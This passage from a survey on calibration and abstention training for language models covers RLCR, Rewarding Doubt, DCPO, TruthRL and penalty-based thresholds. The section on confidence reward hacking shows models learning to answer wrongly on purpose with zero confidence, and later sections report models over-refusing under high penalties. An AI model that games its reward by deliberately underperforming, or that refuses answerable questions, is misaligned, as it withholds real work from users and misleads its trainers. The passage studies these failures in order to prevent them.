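Calibration was excellent in diagnosis, with an ECE of 0.01 for the first answer. On HotpotQA the ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer RLCR model. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, as if one of the answers had to be right, but all three were wrong on more than 70% of questions. The task allowed a lower total, but training didn't correct this tendency. This looks like the problem that Wang and colleagues describe, since the model can't learn that a low total earns more reward if it hardly ever tries one.

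### Confidence in the reasoning

A model can also reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, therefore asks for two confidences, $a$ in the answer and $r$ in the reasoning that led to it. It starts from the RLCR reward for $a$ and subtracts a further penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 0.4\,(a - r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.15\,r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

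A right answer therefore gets the most reward when the model is as confident in its reasoning as in its answer, and a wrong answer gets a larger penalty if the model stated high confidence in its reasoning. No one has to check the reasoning during training, because the penalty depends only on the final answer and the two stated confidence levels.

Lee and Lee trained models on maths and tested them on six unfamiliar sets of reasoning and factual questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 on those sets, compared with 0.20 for RLCR, and an accuracy of 47.3%, compared with 46.0%. With Qwen3-8B, ECE was 0.17 instead of 0.22, and accuracy was also slightly higher. On the Llama model, RL-ARC recovered more than half of the maths accuracy that RLCR had lost.

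Part of the improvement in ECE may come from the model becoming more cautious in general. With the extra penalty, the expected reward is highest when the model reports slightly less than the true probability. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the best answer confidence to report is about 47%. This small bias helps a model that is still overconfident on new tasks, but it would hurt one that was already calibrated.

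Lee and Lee's control experiment with the Qwen2.5 model supports the same conclusion. They randomly shuffled RL-ARC's confidences among the answers, which destroys any link between a confidence and its answer. On the unfamiliar sets, ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19 and the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.27, which is still slightly better than RLCR without shuffling. AUROC was 0.54 for both methods. On those questions, the Qwen2.5 model had mostly learned to be less confident overall, and its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-8B did better, with an AUROC of 0.69 for RL-ARC and 0.66 for RLCR.

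## Confidence rewards that teach wrong answers

RLCR gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence. If a developer doubled the penalty to put more weight on calibration, the model would get a higher reward on hard questions by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls this *confidence reward hacking* and works out which reward functions allow it.

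### When giving up pays more

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of naming Australia's capital correctly and honestly states 40% confidence. With the doubled penalty, it earns $1 - 2(0.6)^2 = 0.28$ if it is right and $-2(0.4)^2 = -0.32$ if it is wrong, which averages −0.08. If it instead writes "Unknown" with zero confidence, it gets neither a reward for correctness nor a penalty, so it earns 0.

For any probability $p$ of being right, an honest attempt earns on average

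$$p\big[1 - 2(1-p)^2\big] - (1-p)\,2p^2 = p(2p-1)$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. A logarithmic score has the same problem. It adds $\ln q$ to the reward for a right answer with confidence $q$, and $\ln(1-q)$ to the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward for an honest attempt, where $q = p$, is then $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative when $p$ is below about 0.65.

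| Chance of being right | RLCR | Correctness with doubled Brier penalty | Correctness with log score | Wrong on purpose, zero confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0 |

If the developer drops the reward for correctness and trains only on a Brier or log score, the model earns more reward by giving up than by making any honest attempt that isn't certain to succeed.

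Calibration metrics can't reveal this failure. A model that answers every question wrongly with zero confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 and a Brier score of 0, the best possible score on each.

### Three conditions for a safe reward

Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. The average reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is $E(q,p) = p\,f(q) + (1-p)\,g(q)$. The researchers require three things:

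- *Interpretability*: $f(q)$ rises with confidence and $g(q)$ falls.
- *Proper scoring*: for every $p$, $E(q,p)$ is highest at $q = p$ and nowhere else.
- *Best effort*: $E(p,p)$, the average reward for an honest attempt, rises with $p$.

The second condition implies the first. The doubled Brier penalty meets both but fails the third. As $p$ goes from 0 to 0.25, the reward for an honest attempt falls from 0 to −0.125, so in that range a model can get a higher reward by sometimes writing gibberish and lowering its stated confidence to match.

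The third condition is quick to check. For a proper scoring rule, the slope of $E(p,p)$ is $f(p) - g(p)$, so a right answer has to earn a higher reward than a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, the gap is smallest at zero confidence, and checking that $f(0) \ge g(0)$ is enough. Under RLCR both are 0, so it only just passes. With the doubled penalty, $f(0)$ is −1 and $g(0)$ is 0, so it fails. If a correct answer is worth 1, the largest safe weight on the Brier penalty is therefore 1.

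The log score fails this check at any weight, because $\ln q$ falls without limit as $q$ approaches 0. A developer can avoid this by setting a minimum confidence. With a minimum of about 0.5%, a log score weighted at 0.19 passes.

### Selective and total collapse

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B for 500 steps with each reward on four sets of questions. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain maths problems. The other two are HotpotQA and HotpotQA-Modified. In HotpotQA-Modified, easy questions keep both relevant paragraphs, medium ones keep one and hard ones keep none. The table gives accuracy in percent.

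| Reward | Modified, easy | Modified, medium | Modified, hard | HotpotQA | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 65.7 | 32.3 | 41.9 |
| Brier or log score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness, doubled Brier penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 65.1 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| Correctness, log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
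| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 65.0 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| Correctness, log score weighted at 0.19 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 65.4 | 31.4 | 42.6 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the model gave up more often on hard questions than on easy ones. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the doubled penalty reduced the number of right answers by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. The log score, which has the higher break-even point, reduced it further at every difficulty level. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero under both rewards, even on the easy problems. By the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

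These rewards give the same score to any wrong answer with zero confidence, whether it is gibberish or the "Unknown" that a developer might be happy to see on a hard question. The point at which the model gives up is also a by-product of the reward formula, and a model that has stopped trying can't get better at hard problems. Selective hacking is easy to miss because overall accuracy may still rise during training.

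The hackable rewards did little harm on HotpotQA, as did the doubled penalty on BigMath. On those two sets, the model trained for correctness was right about two-thirds of the time, compared with less than half on the two where hacking was severe. This fits the break-even points if the model learns one habit for a whole set of questions. But a single habit doesn't explain the selective damage on HotpotQA-Modified, or why accuracy on BigMath's hard problems stayed at 32% even though the reward was higher for giving up. The researchers leave open when a model will learn to exploit the loophole.

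### Leaning towards confidence or doubt

Safe rewards can differ in how they treat overconfidence and underconfidence. RLCR penalizes them equally. Confidence that is 20 percentage points too high or too low lowers the reward by 0.04 on average. The researchers built a range of safe rewards around RLCR, some more lenient towards overconfidence and others stricter.

A strict reward gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.13, and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Training on correctness alone is the least strict option, since it doesn't penalize overstating or understating confidence.

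The trained models mostly followed this order, with average confidence falling relative to accuracy as the rewards became stricter. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses broke the required format. A developer could choose among these rewards to decide whether a model tends to be overconfident or underconfident when it can't learn perfect calibration.

Meeting the three conditions didn't guarantee good accuracy, however. On DeepMath's easy problems, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 53% with the correctness reward, 51% with RLCR and only 33% with the strictest reward. One possible reason is that the strictest reward rises little as the model improves on hard problems. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.016 to the average reward, about half as much as under RLCR.

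### Rewarding Doubt: fixing the answer first

Rewarding confidence with a log score is safe if the reward can't affect the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B this way. The model first answers a question. The researchers then treat that answer as fixed input, have the model state a confidence from 0 to 10, and reward only the confidence. The model can't learn to answer wrongly on purpose for a higher reward, because training never reinforces its choice of answer.

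The reward is $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, with $q$ kept between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid infinite penalties. Before rescaling, the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 2.3 at a confidence of 9 to 6.9 at a confidence of 10. The model therefore gains by choosing 10 over 9 only when it has at least a 98% chance of being right.

The researchers trained on TriviaQA and also tested on medical exam questions (MedQA) and common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA). They compared the method with a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

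| | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | MedQA: ECE | MedQA: AUROC | CommonsenseQA: ECE | CommonsenseQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

Training left accuracy on TriviaQA unchanged at 63.1%. The method separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among ten samples, which had an AUROC of 0.82 and took far more computation per question. The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar subjects, and the model remained as badly calibrated as before on common-sense questions.

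AUROC was similar on other models, at 0.86 to 0.91, but calibration varied more. ECE on TriviaQA was 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.09 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.13 to 0.15 for two Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy also changed slightly in some cases, falling from 66.6% to 65.0% for Llama 3.1. The same weights produce the answers and the confidence, so training one can still change the other.

Fixing the answers also prevents training from improving them. Wang and colleagues therefore applied Rewarding Doubt to a Qwen3-8B model that had already finished reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). On maths, the resulting model matched RLCR's accuracy of about 65%, but its AUROC was slightly lower (0.81 against 0.82) and its ECE was higher (0.17 against 0.14). On eight unfamiliar question sets, its ECE was lower (0.24 against 0.31).

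### Do accuracy and calibration conflict during training?

With DCPO's separate rewards for the answer and the confidence, Ma and colleagues keep the two goals apart within a single training run. They justify this with their proof that the goals conflict in an overconfident model. Its measure of how well the two updates agree is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \bar{q}}\;\text{Cov}(c, q)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for miscalibration, $\bar{q}$ is the average confidence, and $c$ is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. In an overconfident model, raising $\bar{q}$ increases the loss, so the derivative is positive. The covariance is positive if right responses tend to have higher confidence, which makes the whole expression negative.

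This result doesn't directly apply to RLCR, because the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target when deriving how to improve calibration. RLCR's penalty depends on whether each response is right. If a model states 90% confidence on every response, the penalty is 0.01 for right responses and 0.81 for wrong ones, which pushes training towards right answers. The penalty favours wrong answers only when confidence is below 50%. At 20%, a right response loses 0.64 and a wrong one loses 0.04. The reward for correctness still outweighs this difference, but the advantage of being right shrinks from 1 to 0.4. If RLCR's penalty holds back accuracy, it is therefore more likely to do so on hard questions where the model has already learned to state low confidence.

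Ma and colleagues' experiments give more direct support for separating the rewards. In addition to their main maths experiments, they tested Qwen3-8B on code and two other models on maths. The table shows averages over three tests for code and five for maths.

| | Accuracy: RLVR | Accuracy: RLCR | Accuracy: DCPO | ECE: RLVR | ECE: RLCR | ECE: DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, code | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
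| Qwen3-14B, maths | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 14.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

DCPO kept the accuracy that RLCR lost and was about as well calibrated. Wang and colleagues didn't find this advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B on the same kind of maths problems. DCPO's accuracy was 64.7%, between RLVR's and RLCR's. DCPO had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR on maths, but also a lower AUROC (0.78 against 0.82). RLCR's loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on details of the training, and DCPO helps little when RLCR doesn't lose accuracy.

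DCPO's confidence reward has a flaw of its own. The reward is minus the absolute distance between the model's confidence and a target. As in Wang and colleagues' warm-up, the target is halfway between the share of responses that were right and each response's own correctness. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* points out that this reward isn't a proper scoring rule.

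For example, if 40% of responses are right, the target is 0.7 for a right response and 0.2 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which of its responses are right gets the best average reward by always stating 0.2, because most of its responses are wrong, even though the true probability is 0.4. If 60% were right, it would do best by always stating 0.8. An absolute distance rewards the model for stating the more common target, while a squared distance would reward it for stating the average target.

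The mixed target still worked better than either part alone. When Ma and colleagues used only the share of right responses, ECE on maths rose from 0.13 to 0.21. When they used only each response's own correctness, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 58.7%.

### Confidence levels the model never tries

Neither a safe reward nor a separate one helps much if a model rarely states the confidence it should be learning. Wang and colleagues, who found that recent models almost never state low confidence, also calculated what this costs. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, and the model states a confidence within $\delta$ of $p$ only a share $m$ of the time, its expected Brier score is at least

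$$p(1-p) + \delta^2(1-m)$$

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model states a confidence between 10% and 50% in only one of twenty attempts, the model's expected Brier score is at least 0.248, compared with 0.21 if it always stated 30%.

CalibSFT, a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning, trains the model to express the whole range of confidence levels. It uses a balanced set of confidence targets because 61% of the original targets were exactly 0 or 1, from questions that the model always got wrong or always got right. Training on the original targets directly would have replaced one narrow habit of expressing confidence with another.

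The warm-up improved calibration and AUROC for all five reinforcement-learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried, including the two that reward confidence separately.

| | Maths: AUROC | Maths: ECE | Unfamiliar sets: AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Rewarding Doubt after warm-up | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| DCPO | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
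| DCPO after warm-up | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Warm-up only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |

The warm-up alone lowered ECE on unfamiliar questions from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC there fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had become less confident in general, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well. Most of the ability to separate them came from reinforcement learning. Combining the warm-up with reinforcement learning also helped when the model stated its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of as a number.

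Wider exploration could backfire if the reward is hackable. Training can reinforce wrong answers given with near-zero confidence only if the model sometimes produces them, and a warm-up like this makes them more common.

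## Answering only above a chosen level of confidence

A stated confidence of 60% may be enough to answer a pub quiz question but not to recommend the dose of a drug. A developer can build the required confidence into the scoring by deducting a fixed number of points for each wrong answer and none for "I don't know". The larger the penalty, the more confident a model must be for answering to be worthwhile. The model doesn't have to state a number, because its choice to answer or decline shows whether it rates its chance of being right above the threshold.

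### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for this kind of scoring in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining makes some hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, almost inevitable. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern that the model could learn.

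Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think this often fails because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Under such scoring, declining is never the best response, however low the model's confidence. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale, and its instructions may place "I don't know" below a reply that contains factual errors.

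Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that reduces false statements by declining more questions can appear to make a model worse. This part of the argument is about incentives, and the researchers didn't test it by training models. Scoring affects training more directly in RLVR, because the training reward usually scores answers the same way.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

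Their remedy is to choose a threshold $t$ and pay 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p - t$. The average is therefore positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model should answer if its confidence exceeds $t$ and decline otherwise.

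For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ on average, and one with a 70% chance earns $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$. The table gives the average score for answering at several thresholds.

| Chance of being right | $t = 0$, no penalty | $t = 0.5$, penalty 1 | $t = 0.75$, penalty 3 | $t = 0.9$, penalty 9 |
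|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question, and doing so on mainstream tests instead of separate hallucination tests. An unsure model could then guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. The researchers use the term *behavioral calibration* for choosing correctly between answering and declining at every confidence threshold.

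In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) mostly use an equivalent rule that is easier to explain. Declining earns $t$ points and a wrong answer earns 0, so a model offered 75% credit for declining should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. They concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that responds well to stated penalties may still have to work out how much an error would matter.

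### One model for every threshold

Kalai and colleagues proposed a way to test models, and others have turned it into a training reward. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted a single model that works at any confidence threshold. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems.

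In Wu and colleagues' first version, each prompt stated a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the reward followed the rule above. The model learned to decline, but how often it answered barely depended on the threshold. It declined too often even at $t = 0$, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and gave wrong answers even at $t = 1$. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that varying the threshold adds to training. The penalties do vary widely, since one prompt in a hundred would have a penalty of at least 99.

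The second version leaves the threshold out of the prompt. The model always answers and states a confidence $p$, and a simple program withholds the answer if $p$ is below the user's threshold. To train this model, the researchers averaged the reward it would earn over all thresholds.

They first rescaled the rewards to keep them between −1 and 1. Multiplying each reward by $2(1-t)$ and adding $2t-1$ gives 1 for a right answer, $2t-1$ for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, without changing which choice is best at a given threshold. Let $v$ be 1 if the answer is valid and 0 if it isn't. At thresholds up to $p$, the program shows the answer, which earns $2v-1$. At higher thresholds it withholds the answer, which earns $2t-1$. If every threshold counts equally, the average is

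$$\int_0^p (2v-1)\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = p(2v-1) + (p - p^2) = 2pv - p^2$$

Since $v^2 = v$, the formula also equals $v - (p-v)^2$, which is the RLCR reward, so work on two different questions led to the same formula.

Averaging the rewards *without* rescaling them gives the strictest of the safe rewards in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The paper proves that no weighting of the thresholds lets a model earn more reward by deliberately answering wrongly. Wu and colleagues tried a weighting that emphasizes thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a logarithmic reward.

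They also tested a method that doesn't require the model to state its confidence. The PPO algorithm trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward that a response will earn. When the reward is for correctness, this prediction is an estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

### A small model against larger ones

The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems. The researchers asked the larger models to state their confidence but didn't train those models. The researchers report hallucination as a log-scale gain in the ratio of right to wrong answers. The last two columns convert that gain into the ratio itself, one with the model answering every problem and the other averaged over all confidence thresholds.

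| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Smoothed ECE | Right per wrong answer: always answering | Right per wrong answer: all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for correctness | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, $2pv - p^2$ reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
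| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.74 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The $2pv - p^2$ reward more than doubled the small model's ratio of right to wrong answers without lowering its accuracy. GPT-5's ratio rose by only about a quarter but was still higher, because GPT-5 was much better at the problems. The small model did beat GPT-5 on AUROC, but the test suited it because it had trained on maths with this kind of reward.

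SimpleQA, with its obscure factual questions, was a harder test of whether the skill carries over. The small model's AUROC there rose from 0.56 to 0.70, and its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. The paper's abstract describes this error as on par with those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is close to Gemini's 0.45, but Grok 4's was 0.31 and GPT-5's was 0.10.

The small model got only 5.8% of the SimpleQA questions right, so a calibration error of 0.46 means that its average confidence was around 50%. With a threshold of 0.5, it either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer on 54% of questions. On the other 46%, it either gave a wrong answer or withheld a right one. Since it had right answers to only 5.8% of questions, it must have given wrong answers to at least 40%. A threshold protects users only if the model's confidence is roughly calibrated on the kind of question they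 ask.

### Marking doubtful steps

Withholding a whole solution because one step is doubtful wastes the other steps. Wu and colleagues therefore trained versions that give a confidence level for each step, so that an interface can highlight the steps below the user's threshold.

The training data include only whether the final answer is right, so the step confidences have to be combined into a single number for the reward. Multiplying them gives a wrong solution with ten steps at 80% each an overall confidence of 11%, which is reasonable, although 80% may be far too high for the faulty steps. If the overall confidence is instead the lowest step confidence, the model can reach 11% only by giving at least one step 11%, which encourages it to find the weakest step.

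GPT-5 judged whether each step was correct. The AUROC for steps was 0.62 before training, 0.74 after training with the confidences multiplied together, and 0.79 after training with the lowest confidence. This improvement is useful because the training used no labelled steps. The confidences were still poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.26 for the better version.

### TruthRL: a fixed penalty of 1

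A developer who knows roughly how harmful an error is can train for a single confidence threshold. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 50%.

Training uses GRPO, which compares each response's score with the average for its group. Refusals score above average, and so become more likely, only when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. This comparison produces the 50% threshold without a separate estimate of confidence.

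The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other question sets. For the results in the table, the model could also read retrieved documents. The share of questions it declined to answer is 100% minus the shares it answered correctly and incorrectly.

| | CRAG: right | CRAG: wrong | CRAG: declined | Four-set average: right | Four-set average: wrong | Four-set average: declined |
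|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Refusals count as wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When refusals counted as wrong, the model almost stopped declining, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. TruthRL gave 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones per 100 CRAG questions than that model. It still gave more right answers than the untrained model.

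The drawback was greater without documents. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way declined to answer 68.5% of questions on average. Its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% of questions, but its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

After training, the Llama model still answered problems that it could solve. It declined 2.7% of GSM8K's grade-school maths problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. A comparison model trained to refuse through supervised fine-tuning declined 91.3% of the same problems.

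Wei and colleagues also varied the reward $a$ for declining. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $2p - 1$ on average, so the model should answer when $p$ is above $(1+a)/2$. They present the variation as a check on their design, but it also tests whether training responds to the threshold.

| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
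| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Higher thresholds produced more refusals and fewer wrong answers. The researchers prefer the middle threshold, but they score the models with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, which favours that threshold. With a penalty of 3, only the model trained for a 75% threshold scores above zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question.

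### When the penalty gets large

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested a wider range of penalties. They gave a reward of $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and trained a separate model for each $\lambda$. The table shows their results for Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH, a dataset of competition problems.

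| Penalty | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and lost about one right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 was a much worse trade-off, losing about seven right answers for each further wrong answer avoided. The increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a right one does good.

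The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which the solver works out who always lies and who always tells the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and declined almost none. With a penalty of 1, it declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and got fewer than 2% wrong.

High penalties made training less stable. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easier puzzles after about 80 updates, but only 10% by update 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything. A model that always declines may stay stuck, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward and declining always earns the same reward. The model trained with a penalty of 10 did better even when both were scored with a penalty of 20, earning 0.56 points per puzzle compared with 0 for the model that declined everything.

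Mohamadi and colleagues had the same difficulty as Wu and colleagues when they tried to replace the separate models with a single model that reads the penalty in its prompt. The single model declined only slightly more often as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the separate models. Whenever errors carried a penalty on MATH, the separate models also did better than a model trained with an RLCR-style reward. But a model that states its confidence can serve users with different thresholds, so separate models aren't needed for each one.

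A system can also use a model's refusal as a signal to try another model. The researchers passed each logic puzzle from the most cautious model to the least cautious, stopping at the first answer. This method got 88.1% right, with an average of 2.2 attempts per puzzle. However, the last model almost never declines, so the system guesses on the puzzles that all the others refused.

### Abstention in deployed assistants

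In September 2025, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post accompanying the preprint, compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, scored two points higher on accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. In a later test, reported in the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues ran the newer model, GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA twice. It declined 63.2% of the questions when asked in the ordinary way and 1.5% when told to make its best guess. Of the about 62 additional answers per 100 questions, roughly 6 were right and 56 wrong, so the model had declined few questions that it would have got right.

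They also tested four larger models in February 2026. Besides the ordinary test, they tried a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The shares below are calculated from the paper's rounded scores.

| | Ordinary: right | Ordinary: wrong | Ordinary: declined | Safeguard: right | Safeguard: wrong | Safeguard: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
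| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, but it gave about as few wrong answers as Gemini 3 Pro because it declined a third of the questions. The safeguard reduced both wrong answers and accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

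When the question stated the penalty, the models declined more often as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score was 0.18 when the question stated the penalty and 0.05 when it didn't. But the models still didn't decline often enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Mohamadi and colleagues found that 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, responded even less to penalties. On maths, medical and science questions, they typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong, even when the prompt set a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer. The two studies used different models and questions, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results reflects progress.

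In April 2026, a model could still be highly accurate and guess often. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the company Artificial Analysis. That was the highest accuracy up to then, but the model's "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was 86%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions and declined, or only partly answered, about 6%. These figures predate the assistants in use at the end of 2026.

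These scores don't show how a company trained its model. OpenAI writes that indicating uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong, but its post doesn't explain how GPT-5-thinking-mini learned to decline. The company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it gives no numbers that would imply a particular threshold. Kalai and colleagues tested the other companies' models through a public service and don't describe their training. A high rate of refusals could come from a penalty for wrong answers, from fine-tuning on examples of refusal or from something else.

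## Rewarding a model for judging its own performance

Most of the methods so far train a model's confidence by comparing it with the right answer. Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), which Liu and colleagues at Yale and Google Research published in June 2026, mostly compares that confidence with the model's own uncertainty. It also gives extra weight to answers whose quality the model judged accurately. Metacognition is the psychological term for monitoring one's own thinking.

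### Faithful to the model or to the facts

The goal of this training is *faithful calibration*, which means that the confidence a model expresses matches its own certainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, distinguish this from calibration to the facts. They imagine a model that has trained on conspiracy channels and become certain of a false claim. If it states the claim and adds "but I'm really not sure", the doubt is appropriate given the facts, but the model is misreporting its own certainty. Stating the claim flatly would be faithful, but would mislead the reader about the facts.

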